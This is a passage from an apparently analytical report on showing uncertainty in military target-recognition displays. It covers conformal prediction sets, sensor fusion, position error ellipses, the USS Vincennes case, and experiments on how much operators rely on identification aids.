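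| Display | What appears on the screen | Chance that it includes the true identity | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | T-72 | 55% | Every alternative |
| Ranked list | T-72 0.55, T-90 0.30, truck 0.10, bus 0.05 | 100%, if the library covers the vehicle | Time, with four lines to read |
| Coarser label | Tank | 85% | The type of tank, and what else it might be |
| Prediction set | T-72, T-90 or truck | 95% | The order of likelihood, and the bus |

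A ranked list suits an analyst who has time to read it, but the 1996 experiment on lists of matches suggests that it is a poor default for software that raises many false alarms.

A broader label is quicker to read. The software can choose one by starting with the most specific label and moving to broader ones until the total score passes a minimum. With a minimum of 80%, this vehicle becomes "tank", while a vehicle with a T-72 score of 85% stays a "T-72". The result depends on how the designer groups the classes. If trucks and buses are both grouped under "wheeled vehicle" because they look alike, the same label can cover an army truck and a school bus. It is safer to group classes that the operator should respond to in the same way.

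### How software builds a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of identities that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding which identities go on the list. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common "split" version, which works with any classifier:

1. Collect n labelled images that the network did not train on. Here n is 99.
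2. For each image, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the network's score for the true class. A large s means that the network gave the truth a low score.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the values of s from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With α = 0.10, that is the 90th value.
4. For a new object, list every class for which 1 − p is no larger than the threshold.

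If the 90th value is 0.92, the set includes every class with a score of at least 0.08, so the second vehicle's set is T-72, T-90 and truck. The next table uses invented thresholds to show how the set changes with the chosen coverage.

| Chosen coverage | Threshold | Lowest score that gets on the list | Set for the second vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 (80th value) | 0.25 | T-72, T-90 |
| 90% | 0.92 (90th value) | 0.08 | T-72, T-90, truck |
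| 95% | 0.96 (95th value) | 0.04 | T-72, T-90, truck, bus |

The method works because, if the new object comes from the same source as the 99 images, the value of s for its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the values from those images. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true class is on the list. The network's scores don't need to be calibrated for this to hold, although poor scores produce long lists.

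### What the coverage guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over many sets of calibration images and many new objects, so it doesn't mean that the set on the screen has a 90% chance of containing the truth. Hullman and colleagues point out that some published applications make this mistake and call the sets "personalized".

The average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 900 vehicles stand in the open and 100 stand under trees. If the sets contain the true identity for 97% of the first group and 27% of the second, they are right for 873 + 27 = 900 of the 1,000 vehicles. That meets the 90% target, but the sets for vehicles under trees are nearly useless. Rare types have the same problem. If 1% of the objects are missile launchers, the software could omit "launcher" from every set and still reach 90%. Developers can set a separate threshold for each terrain or type,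 but they then need enough calibration images for each.

The coverage a unit gets also depends on the number of calibration images. It typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points with 99 images and by about 0.3 points with 9,999.

The guarantee also assumes that the new objects are exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. New terrain, a new viewing angle or a batch of decoys can break this assumption and can also spoil a calibration. A vehicle type missing from the library can never appear in a set.

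A plain set doesn't show which member is most likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that this leaves people to invent their own way of choosing, whereas they could use a calibrated probability directly in a decision. They cite work showing that sets are the best format for someone who wants to limit the worst possible outcome. An operator worried about hitting a friendly vehicle may therefore want a set, but one searching for launchers probably needs the probabilities as well.

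### Experiments on people using prediction sets

The experiments come from outside the military, and their participants were mostly recruited online. In the newest, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), people did three classification tasks with or without prediction sets. In two of the tasks, the sets helped with some groups of cases more than others. On photographs of people, they helped less where the model was less accurate, and one version, which tried to equalise coverage across groups, lowered human accuracy for some groups. Equalising coverage tends to produce larger sets for the groups that are hard to classify. If the same happens with targets, guaranteeing 90% coverage for a hard-to-recognise launcher may give operators a set too large to help them.

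Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether lists that vary in length (conformal sets) are better than lists that always have three labels. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and to receive conformal sets, three-label lists or no help. Both kinds of list contained the true answer about equally often, and neither showed scores. One task gave people 0.22 seconds to see an object photographed from an awkward angle, which is closer to a soldier's glance than most laboratory tasks are.

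People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-label lists in all three tasks. When naming the emotion in an online comment, they were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets did not consistently save time. Much of the benefit came from cases where the set had only one label, so participants had nothing to choose between. Participants also saw the correct answer after every decision, which operators rarely do. In two of the three tasks, the model's top label alone was still more accurate than the people using its lists.

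*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result for this comparison. In the experiment, 600 people labeled images, choosing from 1,000 possible classes. One group saw the model's top label with its score, another saw the top ten with scores, a third saw a conformal set without scores, and a fourth had no help. Most of the images were degraded with blur, snow or frost that the model had not trained on.

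| Images | Top label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded but easy for the model | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Degraded and hard, about 30 labels in the set | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Degraded and hard, about 91 labels in the set | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Of the three displays, the sets did worst on the easy images and best on the hard ones. But people without any help labelled 52% of the images in the last row correctly, so the sets only avoided the harm that the other two displays did. For the chosen hard images, the sets contained the true label 90% of the time despite the degradation, while the ten-label lists contained it 60% of the time in the second row and 20% in the third. This advantage may not carry over to the field, because the sets are not guaranteed to contain the true label as often with a new kind of camouflage.

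Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the correct one in a tree of categories. On some hard but undegraded images, people who saw the top label were about as accurate as people without help, but their answers were closer to the correct one. A wrong specific label can therefore still suggest the right family. This is some indirect evidence for using coarser labels, though none of the three experiments tested them.

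Designers also have to decide whether the operator may choose an identity outside the set. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people tended to be more accurate when they had to choose from the set, if the model was well calibrated. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes the opposing concern that this restriction can make people's decisions worse. The concern seems stronger for target recognition because an enemy may field a vehicle that is not in the library, so the operator needs a way to answer "something else".

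### Sets that mix military and civilian objects

Sets of the same length can carry very different risks. "T-72 or T-90" leaves only the type of tank uncertain, but if the set is "T-72 or bus", a strike could kill civilians. Suppose the harm of mistaking a T-90 for a T-72 is scored as 1 and the harm of striking a bus as 1,000. If the operator treats the second vehicle as a T-72, the expected harm is 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 from the T-90 and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 from the bus. The bus accounts for nearly all of the expected harm, but a 90% set leaves it out first because it is the least likely identity.

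A mixed set therefore needs a different look, such as a broken outline with the civilian identity written first. The software should also keep the civilian identity on the list even when its score falls below the conformal threshold. This does not weaken the guarantee, because adding an identity to a set cannot make the set less likely to contain the true one.

If any civilian score, however small, triggers the warning, operators will soon ignore it. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, a study of cell images, found that conformal sets reliably included the true class but, compared with experts' lists, often added unlikely ones. A better trigger is a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error would be. In the earlier example, using force required 98% certainty, so a display based on the same harms would mark a set as mixed whenever the civilian classes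 together exceed 2%. "Truck" can mean a military or civilian vehicle, so unless the library separates the two, the software should treat it as possibly civilian.

A mixed set also calls for more evidence. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer, interprets such a set as a sign that the measurements are inconclusive, so the patient needs closer monitoring or more tests, not a change of treatment. The equivalent on a target display is a prompt for another sensor or a closer view.

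### Combining sensors into one number

A second sensor may settle the question, or it may contradict the first. The standard way to combine two sensors is Bayes' rule. Each sensor contributes a likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable its reading is if the object is a tank than if it isn't:

odds after both = odds before × ratio from radar × ratio from infrared

Suppose an object is equally likely to be a tank or not, and two sensors each give a reading that is four times as likely if it is a tank as if it is not. The combined odds that it is a tank are 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. This multiplication assumes that the sensors' errors are unrelated for a given true identity. If the second reading only repeats the first, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. An inflatable tank with a heater inside might fool both an infrared camera and an ordinary one, so multiplying would overstate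 the evidence from their agreement.

The same formula can hide a disagreement. If the radar reading favours a tank by 9 to 1 and the infrared reading favours something else by 9 to 1, then starting from even odds, the combined odds are 1 × 9 × 1/9 = 1, and the screen shows 50%. It would also show 50% if both sensors had picked up only fog. The operator needs a better view in the fog, but if the sensors disagree, one of them is probably faulty or deceived, and the operator should find out which.

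Belief functions handle uncertainty better because they can assign part of a sensor's weight to "undecided". In the table below, the radar data support "tank" and the infrared data support "not a tank", each with a weight of 0.80.

| Source | Tank | Not a tank | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Infrared | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both combined | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Two sensors in fog | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

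The usual method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the weights in pairs. "Tank" from the radar and "undecided" from the camera give 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for "tank", and "not a tank" gets 0.16 in the same way. The pair in which both sensors are undecided gets 0.04. The remaining 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 belongs to the contradictory pair, "tank" and "not a tank". The rule discards this weight and divides the other three by 0.36 so that they add up to 1.

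The combined row now differs from the fog row, but it no longer shows that 64% of the weight was contradictory. The result can be absurd when sensors disagree strongly. Suppose one sensor gives a weight of 0.99 to T-72 and 0.01 to bus, while the other gives 0.99 to T-90 and 0.01 to bus. "Bus" is the only identity that both allow, so Dempster's rule gives it a weight of 1.00. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised the rule with an example like this. Multiplying the same figures as likelihoods under Bayes' rule gives the same answer, so changing the method does not remove the problem. Software should avoid scores of exactly zero, and the display should show the amount of conflict next to the fused result.

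*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of medical signal processing, describes this distinction with terms from subjective logic, which is related to belief functions. Vacuity is a lack of evidence, and dissonance is conflicting evidence. The review suggests that clinicians may find these terms easier to interpret than the split between noise in the data and uncertainty in the model. Military operators might also find them easier.

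### Showing each sensor separately

*Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025), from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, proposes a display that uses subjective logic to help a pilot decide whether another aircraft is friendly, neutral or hostile. For each class, every sensor contributes values for belief, disbelief and ignorance. The software combines these into overall values, but the pilot can still see each sensor's values separately.

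In one example, the overall belief is "enemy" although sensor 2 supports "neutral". The pilot can use knowledge of the mission to decide which sensors to rely on, or look for more information. For instance, the pilot can discount sensor 2 if it is known to perform badly at that range. Such a display can also be hard to read, as the example's caption shows by describing sensor 2 as supporting both "neutral" and "enemy".

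Couch and Miller report no test with pilots. Three sensors, each giving three values for each of three classes, would produce 27 numbers, too many to read while flying. A workable display might show the fused result and a conflict warning, with the details available on request.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from seeing the sources, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model. Half saw only the model's overall verdict. The others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another on the written specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the other two verdicts agreed with each other.

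| Separate verdicts | Correct advice followed: hidden, shown | Wrong advice rejected: hidden, shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 71%, 80% | 38%, 25% |
| Disagreed | 69%, 69% | 46%, 47% |

Seeing the verdicts made people follow the advice more often when the verdicts agreed, even if the advice was wrong, but had no effect when they disagreed. Adding written explanations did not solve this, perhaps because each explanation supported only its own verdict and none explained the conflict.

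The participants reasonably found agreement reassuring, since agreement between independent sources usually is. But in this study the same model produced all the verdicts, and the researchers deliberately made agreement uninformative. Nobody told the participants either fact or gave them feedback from which they could learn it. Agreement between radar and infrared sensors should be more informative because those sources are more independent.

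Mishra and colleagues suggest showing each sensor's label only when the labels conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability. They have not tested this, but it is a sensible starting point for a target display. Developers could measure how often the fused label is right when the sensors disagree and include that figure in the warning, as in "sensors disagree; label right 6 times in 10". This would give the operator a reason to act differently.

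### When the cues themselves are unreliable

Operators also combine conflicting evidence without software. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), 30 people played a soldier who had to shoot only enemies. Four cues separated the sides: uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether the figure paused. Each participant saw ten blocks, each with ten friends and ten enemies. In eight blocks, two figures on one side had one of the other side's cues.

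The misleading cues did not measurably change sensitivity (d'). The false alarm rate also showed no reliable change, staying between 15% and 25%. The bias c and the hit rate did shift slightly between blocks. Bryant and Smith interpret a positive c as readiness to shoot, but under their formula it means reluctance. By the formula, people became slightly more reluctant to shoot in most blocks where some enemies had a friendly cue, which fits the lower hit rates in several of those blocks.

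The changes were mild. Only two figures in twenty had a misleading cue, and their other three cues were correct. All participants also saw the blocks in the same order, so the effect of practice is hard to separate from the effect of the cues. For display designers, the risk is that conflicting evidence may change how readily people shoot without changing how well they recognise targets.

### Drawing an uncertain position

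A dot on a map looks exact, even if the vehicle could be on the next street. An error ellipse shows the area that should contain the vehicle with a stated probability. An ellipse is usually better than a circle because many sensors measure position more accurately in one direction than another. A camera on a low-flying aircraft, for example, may measure a vehicle's bearing accurately but its distance poorly.

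If the errors follow normal curves, each half-axis of the ellipse is

half-axis = σ × √(−2 ln(1 − P))

where σ is the standard deviation in that direction and P is the chosen probability. For P = 90%, the multiplier is 2.15. Standard deviations of 20 metres along the line of sight and 5 metres across it give an ellipse that reaches 43 metres one way and 11 metres the other. A circle with the same 90% probability would have a radius of about 33 metres and cover 2.4 times the area. It could take in houses that the sensor has practically ruled out.

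Operators can misread an uncertainty ellipse as the size of the object, or its edge as a firm limit on where the object can be. One vehicle in ten lies outside a 90% ellipse, and vehicles inside are more often near the centre. The display should print the probability, because a 50% ellipse for the same measurement is about half as long and looks more precise. If two vehicles are inside the ellipse, the display also has to show that the label could belong to either.

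An ellipse fails when the possible positions fall into separate groups. Suppose a tank disappears at a fork and has a 60% chance of being on the left road and a 40% chance of being on the right. An ellipse around both roads is centred on the field between them, where the tank almost certainly isn't. A probabilistic location display avoids this by shading each part of the map according to the chance that the tank is there. It takes up more space and can hide the terrain, so it suits an analyst's map better than a gunner's sight.

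Showing data at its location on a map can help even when the software gives no label. *A Spatial Display for Ground-Penetrating Radar Change Detection* (Quimby, 2013) describes a display for Gopher, an experimental MIT Lincoln Laboratory vehicle that looks for buried objects. Gopher drives along a route it has covered before and compares the new radar data with the old. If the difference is large enough, it stops and prompts the operator to judge. The earlier display showed slices of ground arranged by time and depth, so the operator had to work out where each signal came from. Quimby's display put the signals on a map.

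Thirty untrained volunteers and two expert operators tried both displays. With the map, the share of objects missed fell by 29% and correct answers rose by 4.7%. The 29% is a relative reduction, so a miss rate of 20%, for example, would fall to about 14%. Of the volunteers, 83% preferred the map. The new display also changed the colours, marked places with no data and added an outline of the vehicle, so the map layout may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, the result supports doing such spatial work in software instead of leaving it to the operator.

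### Old tracks and changing values

A position also becomes less certain with age. If the software last saw a tank 60 seconds ago, with a position error of 20 metres, and the tank can drive at 10 metres a second, it could now be up to 620 metres from the reported position. After five minutes it could be about 3 kilometres away, anywhere in an area of about 29 square kilometres, though roads and rivers will usually reduce that area. A symbol still drawn sharply at the last known position would then badly mislead the operator.

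The display can print the time since the last detection and draw a boundary that grows until the sensor finds the tank again. The age of a detection and confidence in the tank's identity need separate marks. Many designers would also fade the symbol with age, but if the display already uses opacity for confidence in the identity, a faded symbol could mean either "probably a tank, seen five minutes ago" or "possibly a tank, seen just now".

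The software may also swap two vehicles' tracks when they pass close together. For example, it may attach a tank's track number to a truck, and the tank's label then follows the truck. A display can warn of this by marking when the tracks crossed and prompting for a new identification.

For many decisions, the trend matters more than the latest value. An aircraft descending towards a ship looks more threatening than one climbing away from it. Two altitude readings give the trend, but noise can hide it. If each reading has a standard error of 100 feet, a climb rate calculated from readings five seconds apart has an error of about 1,700 feet a minute, which is nearly the climb rate of many airliners. With readings 30 seconds apart, the error falls to about 280 feet a minute. Software can do this arithmetic continuously and show an arrow, or the word "climbing", once the trend is clear.

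### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew had about seven minutes between the take-off and the missile launch.

The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and can guide missiles to them. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how Aegis crews prepare packages of semi-automatic and automatic behaviour before a deployment, which the captain can activate later. In this case, people identified the aircraft and the captain decided to fire. Aegis recorded its data, so the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the recordings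 with what the crew had believed.

| Evidence | What the system recorded | What members of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Faster, and increasing |
| Transponder | A code in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | A military Mode II code linked to an F-14 fighter |
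| Route | Inside an airline corridor, a few miles from the centre line | Away from the normal airline path |

The large screens showed the aircraft as a symbol without its altitude, which operators had to read as digits on a small console display. Nothing showed whether the aircraft was ascending or descending, so operators had to remember an earlier reading and compare it with the new one during a surface battle. The investigation proposed studying ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

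The military code probably came from a similar gap. An operator had pointed the transponder query at Bandar Abbas, and the query area did not move with the aircraft. The investigators thought the query had picked up a reply from a military aircraft still at the airport. The crew then attributed that reply to the airliner, which had already flown on. They also checked a list of airline flights, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft.

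The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the false reports largely to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data to fit the expected attack. A later explanation is that someone may have looked up the airliner's old track number. The ship first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that another US warship had given it. If 4474 had then been reassigned to a different aircraft that was descending, someone who looked it up would have seen that aircraft's correct altitude and mistaken it for the airliner's. This explanation is plausible but remains an inference.

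Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly and received the right transponder code, but the crew assigned the identity and wrongly treated the contact as a presumed enemy. Some accounts say Aegis "correctly identified" the airliner because it had the correct data, but a Mode III code does not prove that an aircraft is civilian. A trend arrow would have contradicted the reports of a descent, though it might not have prevented the shooting, since the crew would still have had the false military code.

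## Helping operators rely on the machine to the right degree

Operators have to decide whether to believe a label, however well the display presents it. They rely on recognition software to the right degree if they follow it when it is more likely to be right than they are, and use their own judgment otherwise. Automation bias, which older studies call misuse, means following the software when it is wrong or missing a target that it failed to flag. Algorithm aversion, or disuse in older studies, means rejecting the software's advice when it is right.

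A single error doesn't prove that an operator relied on the software too much. Suppose the software classifies 90% of objects correctly and the operator 80%, each object is either a target or not, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 objects in every 100. The software will be correct on 18 of these and the operator on the other 8. If the operator has no way to tell the 18 from the 8, following the software on all 26 produces the fewest errors, even though it means accepting wrong advice eight times. An investigator who saw only one of those eight cases might call it automation bias.

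Where shooting a friend is much worse than letting an enemy pass, the operator should still hold fire on some of the 26.

### Experiments with identification aids

Much of the research concerns combat identification, or telling friends from enemies. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001), 91 college students looked for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. They worked either without an aid or with one that was correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse (relying on the aid too much) was more common than disuse (relying on it too little) at all three levels of reliability, with average rates of 27% and 13%.

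The 27% appears to be a share of the slides the aid got wrong, and the 13% a share of the slides it got right. If so, a student who ignored the aid would have had about the same error rate on both, and the gap suggests that the aid influenced the students. It does not show that they relied on the aid too much. If the average rates held for the 90% aid, students using it got 0.90 × 87% + 0.10 × 73%, or 86%, of the slides right, when following it every time would have given them 90%. With the 60% aid, the same rates give 81%, compared with 60% for following it every time. The same behaviour can therefore be too little reliance on a good aid and reasonable reliance on a poor one.

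In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a 2003 Virginia Tech study, 12 US military police officers fired live ammunition from a rifle fitted with an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. The number of friendly targets they shot at depended on the aid's reliability, the goggles and the combination of the two. A combined effect makes sense because soldiers who can barely see have little evidence of their own for correcting the aid. The number of enemy targets they missed did not change significantly, but a test of 12 people could easily fail to detect a moderate change. Using the aid did not noticeably slow their shooting.

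Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, compared two aids in a simulated checkpoint built from a video game. One was a box on the rifle that sent a signal to a figure and lit up blue if the figure was a friend. The other was a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. The 24 volunteers came from a Canadian defence laboratory and local universities. With either aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends than without one, and the two aids worked about equally well.

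In a second experiment, another 24 volunteers used only the map. In two of the four rounds, the dots showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. The volunteers still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot at significantly more friendly soldiers. Telling them about the delay made no measurable difference. Their errors went back down in the last round, when the map was back in real time, so tiredness does not explain the result.

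The warning may have failed because it did not show the volunteers where friendly soldiers were now. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres in ten seconds, so a friendly soldier could come into view with no dot nearby. The volunteers could have ignored the map or waited, but their instructions stressed stopping every enemy as quickly as possible. Bryant and Smith added this emphasis because people in earlier trials were too reluctant to shoot. They note that such tracking systems typically lag by several minutes. A display that removes old positions, or draws a growing boundary around them, would probably help more than a warning.

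### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

The rifle aid can positively identify only friends. A figure that does not reply may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken device. The chance that it is an enemy depends on how often friends' devices work. Suppose half the figures are enemies and half are friends, and 80% of friends' devices work. Of every 100 figures, 50 enemies and 10 friends will not reply, so a figure that does not reply has an 83% chance of being an enemy. If only 60% of friends' devices work, the chance falls to 71%.

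A soldier should therefore be more willing to shoot a silent figure in the first case than in the second. If sensitivity (d') is 2 and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best bias c is −0.80 in the first case and −0.46 in the second, compared with 0 when there is no aid. Bryant's *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009) summarises a Canadian project in which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this principle to measure reliance. They compared each participant's bias with the best bias for the aid, which avoided treating every wrong answer as a failure of reliance. A participant whose bias shifted too little had relied on the aid too little, and one whose bias shifted too far had relied on it too much.

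The participants had difficulty judging the aid's reliability on their own. Those who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but their reliance was not closely related to how reliable they believed it was. When the researchers told participants the true reliability, they trusted and relied on the aid appropriately. In a second experiment, changing how the aid was activated and gave feedback affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much people rely on the aid.

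These findings and those of Neyedli's later experiment on how to display the reliability come from a simulator. The project was also meant to include a field test, but Bryant's team cancelled it because they could not find a military exercise that allowed enough experimental control.

Participants understandably struggled to estimate reliability from experience. An aid whose alerts are right 70% of the time gives an average of three false alerts in ten, but has a 38% chance of giving two or fewer. An aid whose alerts are right 90% of the time has a 26% chance of giving two or more. Ten alerts are therefore too few to distinguish the two aids dependably, even if the operator learns whether each alert was correct, which operators in the field may never do.

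Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 drone operators in a US Army simulator a target-identification system that was either 90% or 70% accurate, and found no clear difference in trust between the two groups. But the most tired operators trusted the 90% system more, and the 70% system less, than other operators did. The groups were small, so this result needs repeating before anyone acts on it.

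A single reliability figure can also mislead if the software works much better in some places than in others. The next table uses invented figures for a unit that finds half its objects in the open and half under trees.

| Policy | Right in the open | Right under trees | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the software | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Always follow the operator | 85% | 75% | 80% |
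| Follow the software only in the open | 95% | 75% | 85% |

An operator who knew only the overall figures would always ignore the software and be right 80% of the time. With separate figures for each condition, the operator could be right 85% of the time. To provide these figures, developers have to test the software in each condition, and the unit has to test its operators on the same images.

A confidence score for each object can be even more specific, as long as the software updates it when the view changes. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), a study of airline pilots, reviews evidence that showing a model's confidence has repeatedly improved how people rely on it, but only works if the scores are well calibrated. But in the earlier display experiments with analysts, students and pilots, low confidence also led people to reject advice that was right. Low confidence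 should prompt operators to check the advice rather than do the opposite of what it recommends.

### Military cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who had all attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and then judged ten more.

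In each test trial, the participant answered, usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. The main analysis used only AI advice in the five easier trials, where participants had ten seconds and could still check the aircraft's features themselves.

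| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. Participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice, so the analysis gives little support to the AI explanation.

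The cadets may have had another advantage. The civilians got only 52% of their practice answers right, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer over the machine's. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, but five practice trials measure a person's skill only roughly.

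The high rates of rejecting right advice should be interpreted with more caution. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. Their analysis seems to include trials where the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, because its 516 trials are close to the number of all easier trials in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44% ≈ 519). A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it after receiving matching advice would then count as having rejected that advice.

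The cadets' reported rejection rate of 44.4% corresponds to 229 trials, but a rough calculation suggests that they already agreed with the AI in most of them. If about half the advice was right, the cadets received right advice in about 258 trials. If 77% of their first answers were right, as they were during practice, the cadets disagreed with that advice in only about 60 of those trials. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 380 disagreements, compared with 718 reported rejections. The test was harder than the practice, so the true numbers of disagreements were probably higher. Even so, the similar rejection rates of 44% and 45% are weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse to the AI's advice.

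The experiment also shows little about how people use confidence scores. Participants never saw a score for an individual aircraft, and their only indication of confidence was a description of the adviser's testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, but the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is generally sensible, but the researchers had randomised which advice was right, so the description did not predict accuracy in this experiment.

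The groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to take advice from AI may have changed in those three years. The cadets were all at an American academy and were 72% male, compared with 43% of the civilians. They were also students with no lives at stake, so experienced operators might behave differently. Every piece of advice concerned an aircraft already on the screen, so the experiment could not test whether people miss targets that the software doesn't flag.

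### Judging before seeing the label

Everyone in the West Point experiment gave an answer before seeing the advice. Answering first may have reduced automation bias, and it can also keep the operator useful as a second source of evidence.

Suppose the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 10 before anyone examines it. The software labels it a target, which it is nine times as likely to do for a target as for another object. The odds become 9 × 1/10 = 0.9, or a probability of 47%. The operator, who has not seen the label, also reports a target. If the operator is four times as likely to report this for a target as for another object, and their errors are unrelated to the software's, the odds become 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, or a probability of 78%. If the operator had just repeated the label, the probability would stay at 47%, although the record would show that two sources agreed.

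Many operators will fall between these extremes. The table assumes an operator who sometimes just repeats the software's label and otherwise works independently, saying "target" for 80% of targets and 20% of other objects.

| How often the operator repeats the label | Chance of a target when both say "target" |
|---|---|
| Never | 78% |
| Half the time | 57% |
| Nine times in ten | 49% |
| Always | 47% |

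A commander who assumed that operators always judge independently of the label would assign the same 78% probability to all four cases. Disagreement is still informative, because an operator who is only repeating the label cannot disagree with it. Every "not a target" therefore comes from an independent judgment and lowers the probability that the object is a target to 18%. But operators who usually repeat the label will rarely disagree.

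Even when operators judge first, their errors may not be independent of the software's. If the operator and the software use the same blurred image, both may mistake the same truck for a tank, and the factor of 4 is then too high. Developers can estimate the right factor by testing operators on objects that the software labelled "target", some correctly and some not.

According to Zhang and colleagues, asking people to decide before they see a recommendation, or making them wait for it, is effective at getting them to think about it. However, users dislike both methods and get no help while forming their own judgment. Deciding first may also increase algorithm aversion. People may defend an answer they have committed to, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

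This method works only when the operator has enough time. An image analyst can record a judgment before opening the label, at least for objects that might lead to a strike, but a gunner facing an armed vehicle may not have time to judge it both before and after seeing the label. One compromise is to show where an object is but withhold its identity. Zhang and colleagues describe a medical system by Lindvall and colleagues that directs pathologists to parts of an image that may contain a tumour, without showing the software's classification or confidence. The designers set a low threshold so that the software would miss few tumours. A target display could likewise draw a plain box and reveal "T-72" only after the operator has looked.

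The operator also needs evidence for judging the machine's label. A raw infrared image provides it, but a raw SAR image does so only if the operator can read radar images. An operator who cannot will probably have to guess or repeat the label, so asking them to confirm it mostly adds delay.

Zhang and colleagues tested another way of helping people think for themselves, using 32 professional pilots who had to choose where to land when they could not reach their planned airport. One version of the software recommended airports after an emergency began. Another showed possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as a wet runway, but made no recommendations. This continuous support helped pilots consider factors beyond the system's limits, and combining it with recommendations led to faster decisions. A target display could similarly show nearby friendly units, or indicate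 which parts of a vehicle are hidden, before it offers a label. Choosing an airport is quite different from identifying a tank, so developers would need to test this with military operators.

### Explaining a label

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's label, which can reveal some errors. Shaya's networks used the ground around the vehicle to classify many radar images, and a heat map that highlighted mostly ground would give an operator good reason to doubt the label. Heat maps are less useful when the software relies on the right object but mislabels it. If the software mistakes a T-90 for a T-72, a bright patch on the turret shows only that the turret affected the label, but the operator may take it as confirmation.

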